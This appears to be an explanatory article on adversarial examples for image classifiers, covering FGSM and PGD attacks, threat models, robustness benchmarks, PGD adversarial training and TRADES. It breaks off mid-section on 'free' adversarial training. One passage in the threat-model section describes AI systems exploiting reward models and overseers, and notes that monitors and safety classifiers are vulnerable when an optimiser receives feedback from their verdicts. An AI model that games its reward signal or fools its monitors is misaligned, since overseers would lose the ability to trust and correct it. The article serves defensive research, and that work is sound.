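# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent, and evolution strategies as a proposed alternative

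## What is an adversarial example, and what must a defence achieve?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the textbook case, a neural network classifies a photograph correctly but labels the altered version an ostrich, even though a person sees no difference between the two. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the network on such inputs. It usually finds them by projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an input in repeated small steps along a gradient to raise the network's error. PGD training helps, but it takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

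Evolution strategies train a network without computing gradients, by trying random changes to its weights and moving towards the changes that score better. Some researchers expect networks trained this way to resist attack more easily. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as resisting an attack, which researchers have got wrong for many published defences.

### Two gradients of the same loss

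An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights, written $\theta$. Its input $x$ is a list of pixel values, and its output is one score $z_i$ for each class. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

The loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network does on an image $x$ whose true class is $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the true class. It is close to zero when $p_y$ is close to 1, about 2.3 when $p_y$ is 0.1, and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero.

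The loss $J$ depends on both the weights $\theta$ and the image $x$, so one can differentiate it with respect to either. Training moves the weights against the weight gradient, $\nabla_\theta J$, to lower the loss. This gradient has one entry per weight and holds the image fixed. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the input gradient, $\nabla_x J$, which has one entry per pixel value, moving the pixels along it to raise the loss. Training and attack both compute their gradients by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the layers.

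For cross-entropy, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give an input gradient that simplifies to:

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

Following the gradient lowers the score of the right class and raises the scores of the wrong ones, each in proportion to the probability it already has. When $p_y$ is very close to 1, every term shrinks towards zero, and the computer may round the whole gradient to exactly zero. If a network is extremely confident, this attack may therefore have no direction to follow, even if there are adversarial examples all around the image.

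### From the first examples to a one-step attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered the phenomenon in image networks and gave it its name. They looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes a classifier $f$ output a chosen wrong class $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

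The second condition keeps all $m$ pixel values in their legal range. They solved the problem approximately with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, and found a close adversarial example for every image they tried. They tested small networks on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), AlexNet, which classifies photographs, and a network of about a billion weights trained on YouTube images.

Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. The digits were hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

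The changes also carried over between networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves, trained networks on each, and built adversarial examples against a network from the first half. A network trained on the second half misclassified 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the same changes by roughly two thirds, the error rose to 43%, while random noise of the new size caused only 2.7%. An attacker can therefore build examples on a substitute network and use them against a network they cannot inspect.

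Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are rare but densely scattered among ordinary images, like the rational numbers among the reals. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation. If a change $\eta$ moves each of the $n$ inputs to a purely linear score $w^\top x$ by at most $\epsilon$, the score changes by $w^\top \eta$. The change that raises the score most is $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which matches the sign of every weight. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays tiny.

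A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If, for example, $\epsilon = 0.031$ and every weight has size 0.01, the matched change shifts the score by about 0.95. A change of the same size with random signs typically shifts the score by about 0.017, some 55 times less, because its effects mostly cancel out.

Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that real networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, with the input gradient in place of the weights. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

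$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker runs backpropagation once, keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, and moves every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. For logistic regression, the simplest two-class linear model, this is the worst possible change of that size. One such model separated handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised the error to 99%. For deep networks, FGSM only approximates the worst change. At the same $\epsilon$, a maxout network (a deep architecture of the time) misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained with random noise of that size still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples.

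It is less settled how far the linear explanation accounts for all this. In its favour, Goodfellow and colleagues found wrong answers across broad ranges of $\epsilon$ along the gradient direction, which suggests that the errors do not lie in scattered pockets. However, many modern networks are piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the FGSM direction crosses significantly more boundaries between linear pieces than a random direction does. The network is therefore not strictly linear between an image and its adversarial version. FGSM can work without strict linearity as long as the loss rises on average along the way, and its success rates suggest that this often happens.

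### Threat models and budgets

Nobody can defend a classifier against arbitrary changes, because an attacker who is allowed to replace the whole image can turn a cat into a dog. A defence therefore needs a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide this into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

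Some attackers want the model to make any mistake, while others want it to predict a particular wrong class. In malware detection, usually the only mistake that matters is classifying a malicious program as harmless.

The attacker can also be an AI system. The research nonprofit FAR.AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that most proposals for aligning a powerful AI system rely on helper networks to train or check it, and that these helpers are likely to be exploitable. The clearest case is a reward model, a network that scores another system's outputs. Training pushes that system towards whatever scores highest, including outputs that exploit the reward model's errors. FAR.AI pointed to reward models that give high scores to gibberish, and to an adversary that beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo in 97% of games after training with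 less than 14% of KataGo's compute. By what FAR.AI calls subjective ratings, the risk is high for reward models and overseers that supply a training signal, and low to medium for auditing tools, because training doesn't directly reward the main system for fooling them. By the same reasoning, a monitor or safety classifier is at risk to the extent that an optimiser receives feedback from its verdicts.

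For images, researchers usually express capability as a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ on the size of the change $\delta$. Two measures of size dominate:

$$\ell_\infty:\ \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \qquad\qquad \ell_2:\ \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \epsilon$$

An $\ell_\infty$ budget caps the change to each pixel value separately, while an $\ell_2$ budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets the budgets at 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is divided by 255 to give a value between 0 and 1. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 values by up to eight levels, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere from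 112 to 128. The $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3 levels per value if the attacker spreads it evenly, or half the full range if the attacker changes only one value. Changing every value by the full $\ell_\infty$ budget gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.7, well over the $\ell_2$ budget.

These thresholds are conventions based on the idea that such a small change should not alter what the picture shows. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum, because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that attacks at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors spot the altered images almost perfectly. This objection is fair for attackers who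 ignore the detector, but an attacker who knows about it can try to fool both the detector and the model.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, while in a black-box attack they see only its outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds grey-box attacks, where the attacker has partial knowledge, and no-box attacks, where they lack even direct access. Researchers mostly test in the white-box setting. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Robustness to a white-box attacker also implies robustness to a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold.

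### Measuring robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is stricter, counting an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every change within the budget. Random trials are a poor way to measure robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Calculating robust accuracy exactly is impractical for large networks, because the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer.

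Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The robust accuracy that papers report is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed on images where the first one failed.

A small teaching experiment shows how much measured robustness depends on the test conditions. *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) trained one compact network on MNIST and attacked it with FGSM and with 20 steps of PGD.

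| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% |
| 0.20 | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% |

The network is the same in every row, so one could call it robust by quoting 95% or broken by quoting 0.4%.

To limit this freedom, Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user:

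- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, which stays the same when a network multiplies all its scores by a constant, so that inflated confidence cannot flatten it; this runs against nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class;
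- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers and found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 35.82% under Square Attack, but 0.00% under the other two. Another network kept 58% under FAB and 71% under Square Attack, but only about half a percent under the second attack. Relying on any one of the four attacks would therefore have been unsafe. By contrast, the robust accuracy of a 2018 network trained on PGD examples fell only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

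Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test, and it can still overestimate a defence's robustness. Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence after studying how it works. One entry on the RobustBench leaderboard has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack tailored more closely to its design. The leaderboard excludes some kinds of model, including networks whose input gradients are generally zero and networks whose outputs involve randomness, because Croce and colleagues know of no standard test that measures their robustness reliably.

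In April 2026 the leaderboard listed an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255. The first-place entry, a network adversarially trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Its clean accuracy was about one point lower than the ordinary network's, and it still misclassified roughly a quarter of the images under attack.

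## How does adversarial training with PGD work?

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies no test images correctly under AutoAttack, partly because its training never penalised mistakes on altered images. Adversarial training adds that penalty. Throughout training, the trainer repeatedly attacks the current network and updates its weights on the attacked images instead of the originals. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this in 2014, with FGSM as the attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced FGSM with PGD and wrote the aim of training as a single optimisation problem.

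### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that give a low average loss after an attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows:

$$\min_{\theta} \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

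As before, $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, $x$ an image and $y$ its true class. The change $\delta$ must come from $\mathcal{S}$, the set of changes that the threat model allows, such as all those within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$. The maximum is the highest loss that any of these changes can cause while the weights stay fixed. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that images and labels come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. In practice, the trainer averages over training images. The goal of training is to find the weights that minimize $\rho(\theta)$, the average worst-case loss.

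The inner problem is to find the worst change for fixed weights, and the outer problem is to find the best weights against such changes. An attacker only needs to solve the inner problem. Mądry and colleagues trace nested problems of this kind to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s.

A low worst-case loss is a stronger guarantee than resistance to any particular attack. If the cross-entropy loss is below $\log 2$, about 0.69, the network gives the true class more than half of the probability. So if the inner maximum for an image is below $\log 2$, no attack limited to the allowed changes can make the network misclassify it, including attacks not yet invented.

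The inner maximum, like exact robust accuracy, is impractical to compute for a large network. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that an attack gives only a lower bound on this maximum, which is the loss at the one bad input it finds. PGD training minimises this lower bound and relies on the bound being close to the maximum.

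### The PGD update and the training loop

PGD climbs the loss in small steps and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it clips each pixel value to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Implementations also clip to the legal range of pixel values. FGSM is the special case of one step with $\alpha = \epsilon$, starting from the original image.

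PGD uses the sign of the gradient for the same reason as FGSM, and Mądry and colleagues add that this makes the step size easier to set. But Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, criticise the standard update for ignoring the size of the gradient, so that a pixel with almost no effect on the loss moves as far as one with a large effect.

The whole training loop goes as follows:

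1. Draw a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within its budget.
3. Hold the weights fixed, compute the input gradient at the current point by backpropagation, and move every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Treat the attacked images as ordinary training data with the original labels, compute the weight gradient of their average loss, and take one step against it.
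7. Go on to the next batch, attacking it with the new weights.

With seven PGD steps, each weight update takes eight rounds of backpropagation instead of one. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running PGD from several starting points within a batch, since every image gets a new random starting point each time it appears.

### One update by hand

Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs and weights $w = (2, -1)$, and predicts $+1$ when the score $w^\top x$ is positive. The input $x = (0.3, 0.2)$ has true label $y = +1$. Its margin, $m = y\,w^\top x$, is $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$, so the classifier is right. The budget is $\epsilon = 0.2$, the step size is $\alpha = 0.1$, and PGD starts from $x$ itself to keep the numbers simple.

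The logistic loss, $J = \log(1 + e^{-m})$, is cross-entropy for two classes, and it rises as the margin falls. Its input gradient is $-\sigma(-m)\,w$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is always positive. The gradient's signs are therefore $(-1, +1)$ at every step, so PGD lowers the first input by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1.

| Step | Point before projection | Point after projection | Margin |
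|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.4 |
| 1 | (0.2, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.1 |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.4) | −0.2 |
| 3 | (0.0, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.4) | −0.2 |

The third step would move each input 0.3 from its starting value, so the projection pulls both back to 0.2 away, and PGD stays at (0.1, 0.4). In this example PGD finds the worst case. For a linear classifier, the lowest margin any allowed change can produce is the clean margin minus $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is $0.4 - 0.2 \times 3 = -0.2$.

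Now the weights move. At the attacked point, the weight gradient of the loss is $-\sigma(0.2) \times (0.1, 0.4)$, and $\sigma(0.2)$ is about 0.550. With a learning rate of 1, the new weights are:

$$w = (2, -1) + 0.550 \times (0.1, 0.4) \approx (2.055, -0.780)$$

The clean margin is now 0.460, the absolute weights sum to 2.835, and the worst-case margin is $0.460 - 0.2 \times 2.835 \approx -0.107$. The classifier still fails under attack, but less badly than before. An ordinary update on the clean input with the same learning rate would have left the worst-case margin at $-0.156$. Two more rounds of adversarial training would bring it to about $+0.07$.

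The sum of the absolute weights fell from 3 to 2.835 because the second weight shrank more than the first grew. Something similar happens in deep networks. Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?*, point out that a small sign step of size $\alpha$ raises the loss by about $\alpha$ times the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient's entries. If we ignore the projection, PGD training is then roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on the input gradient along the attack's path.

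### Danskin's theorem

Step 6 of the loop treats the attacked image as fixed data, even though changing the weights may change which image is worst. A theorem that Danskin published in 1967 gives conditions under which the trainer can safely ignore this dependence.

For a single image, write $g(\theta, \delta) = J(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ for the loss after a change $\delta$, and $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} g(\theta, \delta)$ for the worst-case loss. Suppose that $\mathcal{S}$ is closed and bounded, and that the weight gradient of $g$ exists everywhere and varies continuously with both the weights and the change. Then the slope of the worst-case loss in any direction $h$ is:

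$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in \delta^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta)$$

where $\delta^*(\theta)$ is the set of changes that attain the maximum. If only one change $\delta^*$ attains it, this simplifies to:

$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

The trainer can find the worst input, hold it fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to the weights as usual. Intuitively, a small change to the weights moves the worst input only slightly, and near a maximum, a small move within the allowed range adds almost nothing to the loss.

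The linear example confirms this. Its worst-case margin is $w^\top x - 0.2\,(|w_1| + |w_2|)$. At $w = (2, -1)$, the derivative with respect to the first weight is $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$, and with respect to the second it is $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$. These are the coordinates of the attacked point, and differentiating the margin with that point held fixed gives the same values.

### What the theorem leaves open

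When several inputs tie for worst, stepping against the weight gradient at one of them can raise the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues had drawn the stronger conclusion from the theorem that this step lowers the loss even with ties. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss at every learning rate. The original proof shows that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss. If there is a single worst input, moving the opposite way must then lower it, but with ties it may not.

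For example, suppose an image has two candidate attacks whose losses, up to a constant, are $\theta_1 + 2\theta_2$ and $\theta_1 - 2\theta_2$, and both weights are zero, so the attacks tie. If PGD finds the first attack, the weight gradient is $(1, 2)$, and a step with learning rate $t$ moves the weights to $(-t, -2t)$. This lowers the loss under the first attack by $5t$ but raises it under the second by $3t$, so the worst case is now worse. Averaging the two gradients gives $(1, 0)$, and a step against that lowers both losses by $t$. Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, likewise uses several adversarial examples for each input. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts the method to language tasks, also notes that making a model less sensitive to one adversarial example does not guarantee that it becomes less sensitive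 to the others.

Ties between worst inputs would matter less for PGD training if neural-network losses were convex in the weights, but they are not. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the convex form of the theorem, in which the gradient at any worst input is a subgradient of the worst-case loss, meaning the slope of a line or plane that touches the loss from below. When the loss is convex, optimisers that follow subgradients with shrinking steps still reach the minimum, even though single steps may go uphill.

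It is unclear how much the error matters in practice. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that their method gained robustness faster than PGD training early on in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales the network's internal values across each batch). PGD training still did better in the more usual networks with batch normalisation and ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why.

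Common networks also fail the theorem's smoothness condition, because ReLU units are not differentiable at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land exactly on such a point. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead calls for a generalised version of the theorem.

I think the bigger limitation is that PGD finds only a local maximum, because the loss as a function of the input has many peaks.

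Mądry and colleagues answer that the theorem can be applied to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point. This only shows that the step lowers the loss at the example PGD found, and the loss at a worse example elsewhere in the original region may not fall. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* shows that a poor inner solution can even make the weight gradient zero, which stalls training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem "does not strictly apply" and relies instead on good results in practice. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of the theorem for approximate maximisers, but PGD comes with no bound on how far its answer is from the maximum.

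Alternating between attacks and weight updates may not converge, even if every attack is optimal. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) model training as a game in which the attacker and classifier take turns playing the best response to each other. They prove that this process can fail to converge even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium with a robust classifier. The loop above takes one small weight step per attack instead of switching directly to the best response, so their result suggests that PGD training could also fail to converge but doesn't prove it.

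### Do different starting points reach similar losses?

Mądry and colleagues measured how good PGD's local maxima are, since theory doesn't settle the question. They ran PGD 20 times from random starting points on individual images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, the loss rose quickly and levelled off at similar values across runs. They repeated this from 100,000 starting points for a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and were much lower for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones.

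The runs reached different peaks. Their end points lay about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the loss dipped along the straight line between any two of them. The loss seems to have many separate peaks of nearly equal height, so it matters little which one PGD reaches.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on input gradients will find much higher losses than PGD does, and that a network trained to withstand PGD will therefore withstand all such attacks. They acknowledge that isolated maxima with higher loss could exist where gradient methods rarely find them. The conjecture also depends on informative gradients, and surviving PGD is much weaker evidence of robustness without them. Zheng and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial examples, using an input layer that rounds pixel values almost to fixed levels. The network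 kept 78.01% accuracy under 20-step PGD, but only 34.43% when the attacker replaced that layer's gradient with a smoother approximation.

### The original results

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues let the attack change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and trained with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01. A network of the same design with standard training had an accuracy of 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM. The PGD-trained network scored 98.8% on clean digits, 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under the 40-step attack used in training. Their strongest attack, 100 steps with 20 restarts, reduced its accuracy to 89.3%.

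Such numbers are unusually easy to get on MNIST. Zheng and colleagues note that over 80% of the pixels in an average digit are pure black or pure white, and only about 6% are close enough to mid-grey for a change of 0.3 to push them across it. Rounding every pixel to black or white therefore removes most of the attack. The PGD-trained network had learned to do something like this. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer did anything, and each passed on only the pixels above a certain brightness. But when Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand and skipped adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

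CIFAR-10 was harder. The budget was 8 levels out of 255, and training used 7 PGD steps of 2 levels each. They trained a standard residual network and a version with layers ten times wider:

| Network | Trained on | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
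| Wide | Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The rows for FGSM training show how training can fail when the inner attack is weak. Both networks classified FGSM examples better than clean images, but classified no PGD examples correctly. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces such a narrow set of examples that a network can overfit to them. The training loss was therefore very low even though the worst-case loss was very high. At smaller perturbation budgets, where the loss is closer to linear, FGSM finds much the same examples as PGD and the problem is less severe.

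After PGD training, the wide network did better than the standard one, both on clean images and under attack. Mądry and colleagues found the same on MNIST, where they began with a tiny network and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but with PGD training they gave the same answer for every image. A robust classifier has to give one answer throughout a box around each training image, which requires a more complicated boundary than separating single points does.

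Attacks were less effective without access to the network's weights. The wide network had 64.2% accuracy on PGD examples built using an independently trained copy, compared with 45.8% on examples built using its own gradients.

### How TRADES changes the objective

The min-max objective trains on attacked images alone and has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one. They start from the fact that an attacker's successes come in two kinds, images the network already gets wrong and images it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary:

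$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss. Dong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations*, write it as:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[J(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities for $x$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, measures how far $q$ is from $p$ and is zero when they are equal. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second penalises any change within the budget that alters the network's prediction. Raising $\beta$ puts more weight on the second term.

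TRADES still uses PGD to solve the inner problem, but PGD now looks for the change that moves the prediction furthest, instead of the change that most raises the loss on the true class. PGD can't start from the clean image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero there, so TRADES first adds a little random noise. The second term doesn't use the label, so a trainer can also apply it to unlabelled images.

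Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 whose label flips every $\epsilon$. A classifier that gets every clean input right has a robust error of 100%, because the attacker can always move an input far enough to change the classifier's answer. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an error of 50% with or without an attack. The example is artificial because the true label changes within the attack budget, whereas budgets for photographs are meant to be too small for that. It proves that clean accuracy and robustness can conflict, but gives little indication of how much they must conflict on real images.

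In their CIFAR-10 experiments, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 in an 18-layer network increased robust accuracy from 26.53% to 50.64% but reduced clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. A larger network trained with TRADES at $\beta = 6$ reached 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 84.92% clean accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 47.04% under the same attack and 87.30% clean accuracy. At $\beta = 1$, TRADES did better than that network on both measures, with 49.14% and 88.64%, so its improvement did not come only from giving up clean accuracy for robustness.

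When the network misclassifies the clean image, the second term in TRADES pulls the attacked prediction towards that wrong answer, whereas the original objective would pull it towards the true label. Dong and colleagues correct the clean prediction before matching the attacked one to it. They also use an evolution strategy to search for threatening variations in the network's internal features, but the search starts from an example that PGD has found.

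### Why PGD training became the standard

PGD training owes its standing largely to surviving attacks that broke rival defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked nine recent defences. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the other defences tested on that dataset fell to between 0% and 15%. Mądry and colleagues had reported accuracies under attack of 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, and had publicly invited other researchers to attack their networks. A year of attempts lowered these figures only to 88.79% and 44.71%, the lowest accuracies from any known attack that Zheng and colleagues listed later in 2018. AutoAttack later lowered the CIFAR-10 figure only slightly further.

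The method is also simple enough to build on. It needs no special layers and no randomness at test time, and researchers can change the attack or loss without changing the rest of the training loop, as TRADES does. In 2024, De Palma and colleagues still called adversarial training the most successful empirical defence. By then, the best robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 were far higher than in 2017.

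## What does PGD training cost, and how far can the cost be cut?

PGD training takes a lot of computation because it runs an attack before every weight update. An ordinary update takes one forward pass through the network, to compute the loss, and one backward pass, to compute the weight gradient. Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass to compute the input gradient, so an update with $K$ steps takes $K+1$ pairs of passes. That is 2 pairs for FGSM, 8 for the 7-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and 41 for their 40-step attack on MNIST.

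Measured times can match this count closely. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed several methods on CIFAR-10 with a single graphics card. An epoch (one run through the training images) took 104.9 seconds with 7-step PGD training, 8.0 times the 13.1 seconds for a method with one pair of passes per update. FGSM training took 25.4 seconds.

The inner steps can skip part of this work. In a backward pass, each layer multiplies the gradient it receives by its weights, to get the gradient for the layer below, and by its inputs, to get its weight gradient. PGD holds the weights fixed during the inner steps, so they don't need the second multiplication. The forward pass and the two backward multiplications take roughly equal amounts of arithmetic, so an inner step can take about two thirds as much as an ordinary training step, and 7-step PGD training can require about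 5.7 times as much as ordinary training instead of 8. On MNIST, Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, measured about $5.4 + 2.65K$ seconds per epoch with $K$ inner steps, so each inner step added only about half the time of an ordinary epoch. An ordinary epoch also includes fixed work, such as loading images, which the attack doesn't repeat.

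The YOPO method skips more computation. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that the altered pixels interact directly only with the first layer's weights. YOPO therefore computes the gradient at the first layer's output and reuses it for several changes to the image, which avoids most of the full passes through the network.

Even with faster methods, larger networks and extra data multiply the computation needed for training. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that networks with 101 and 152 layers took 1.7 and 2.4 times as long to train as one with 50 layers. The leading RobustBench entry uses 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, Shafahi and colleagues report that one earlier team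 needed 128 graphics cards to train against a 30-step attack.

### Getting both gradients from one backward pass

Shafahi and colleagues observed that a single backward pass can produce the weight gradient and the input gradient together, since both use the same intermediate results. Their "free" training uses the first to update the weights and the second to update the attack. It then repeats this on the same batch $m$ times, so that the attack can build up over several steps:

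1. Compute the loss on the batch with its current changes, and get both gradients from one backward pass.
2. Update the weights.
3. Use the input gradient to take a full FGSM step from the current changes, and clip the result to the budget.
4. After $m$ repeats, go on to the next batch, starting from the changes left over from the last one.

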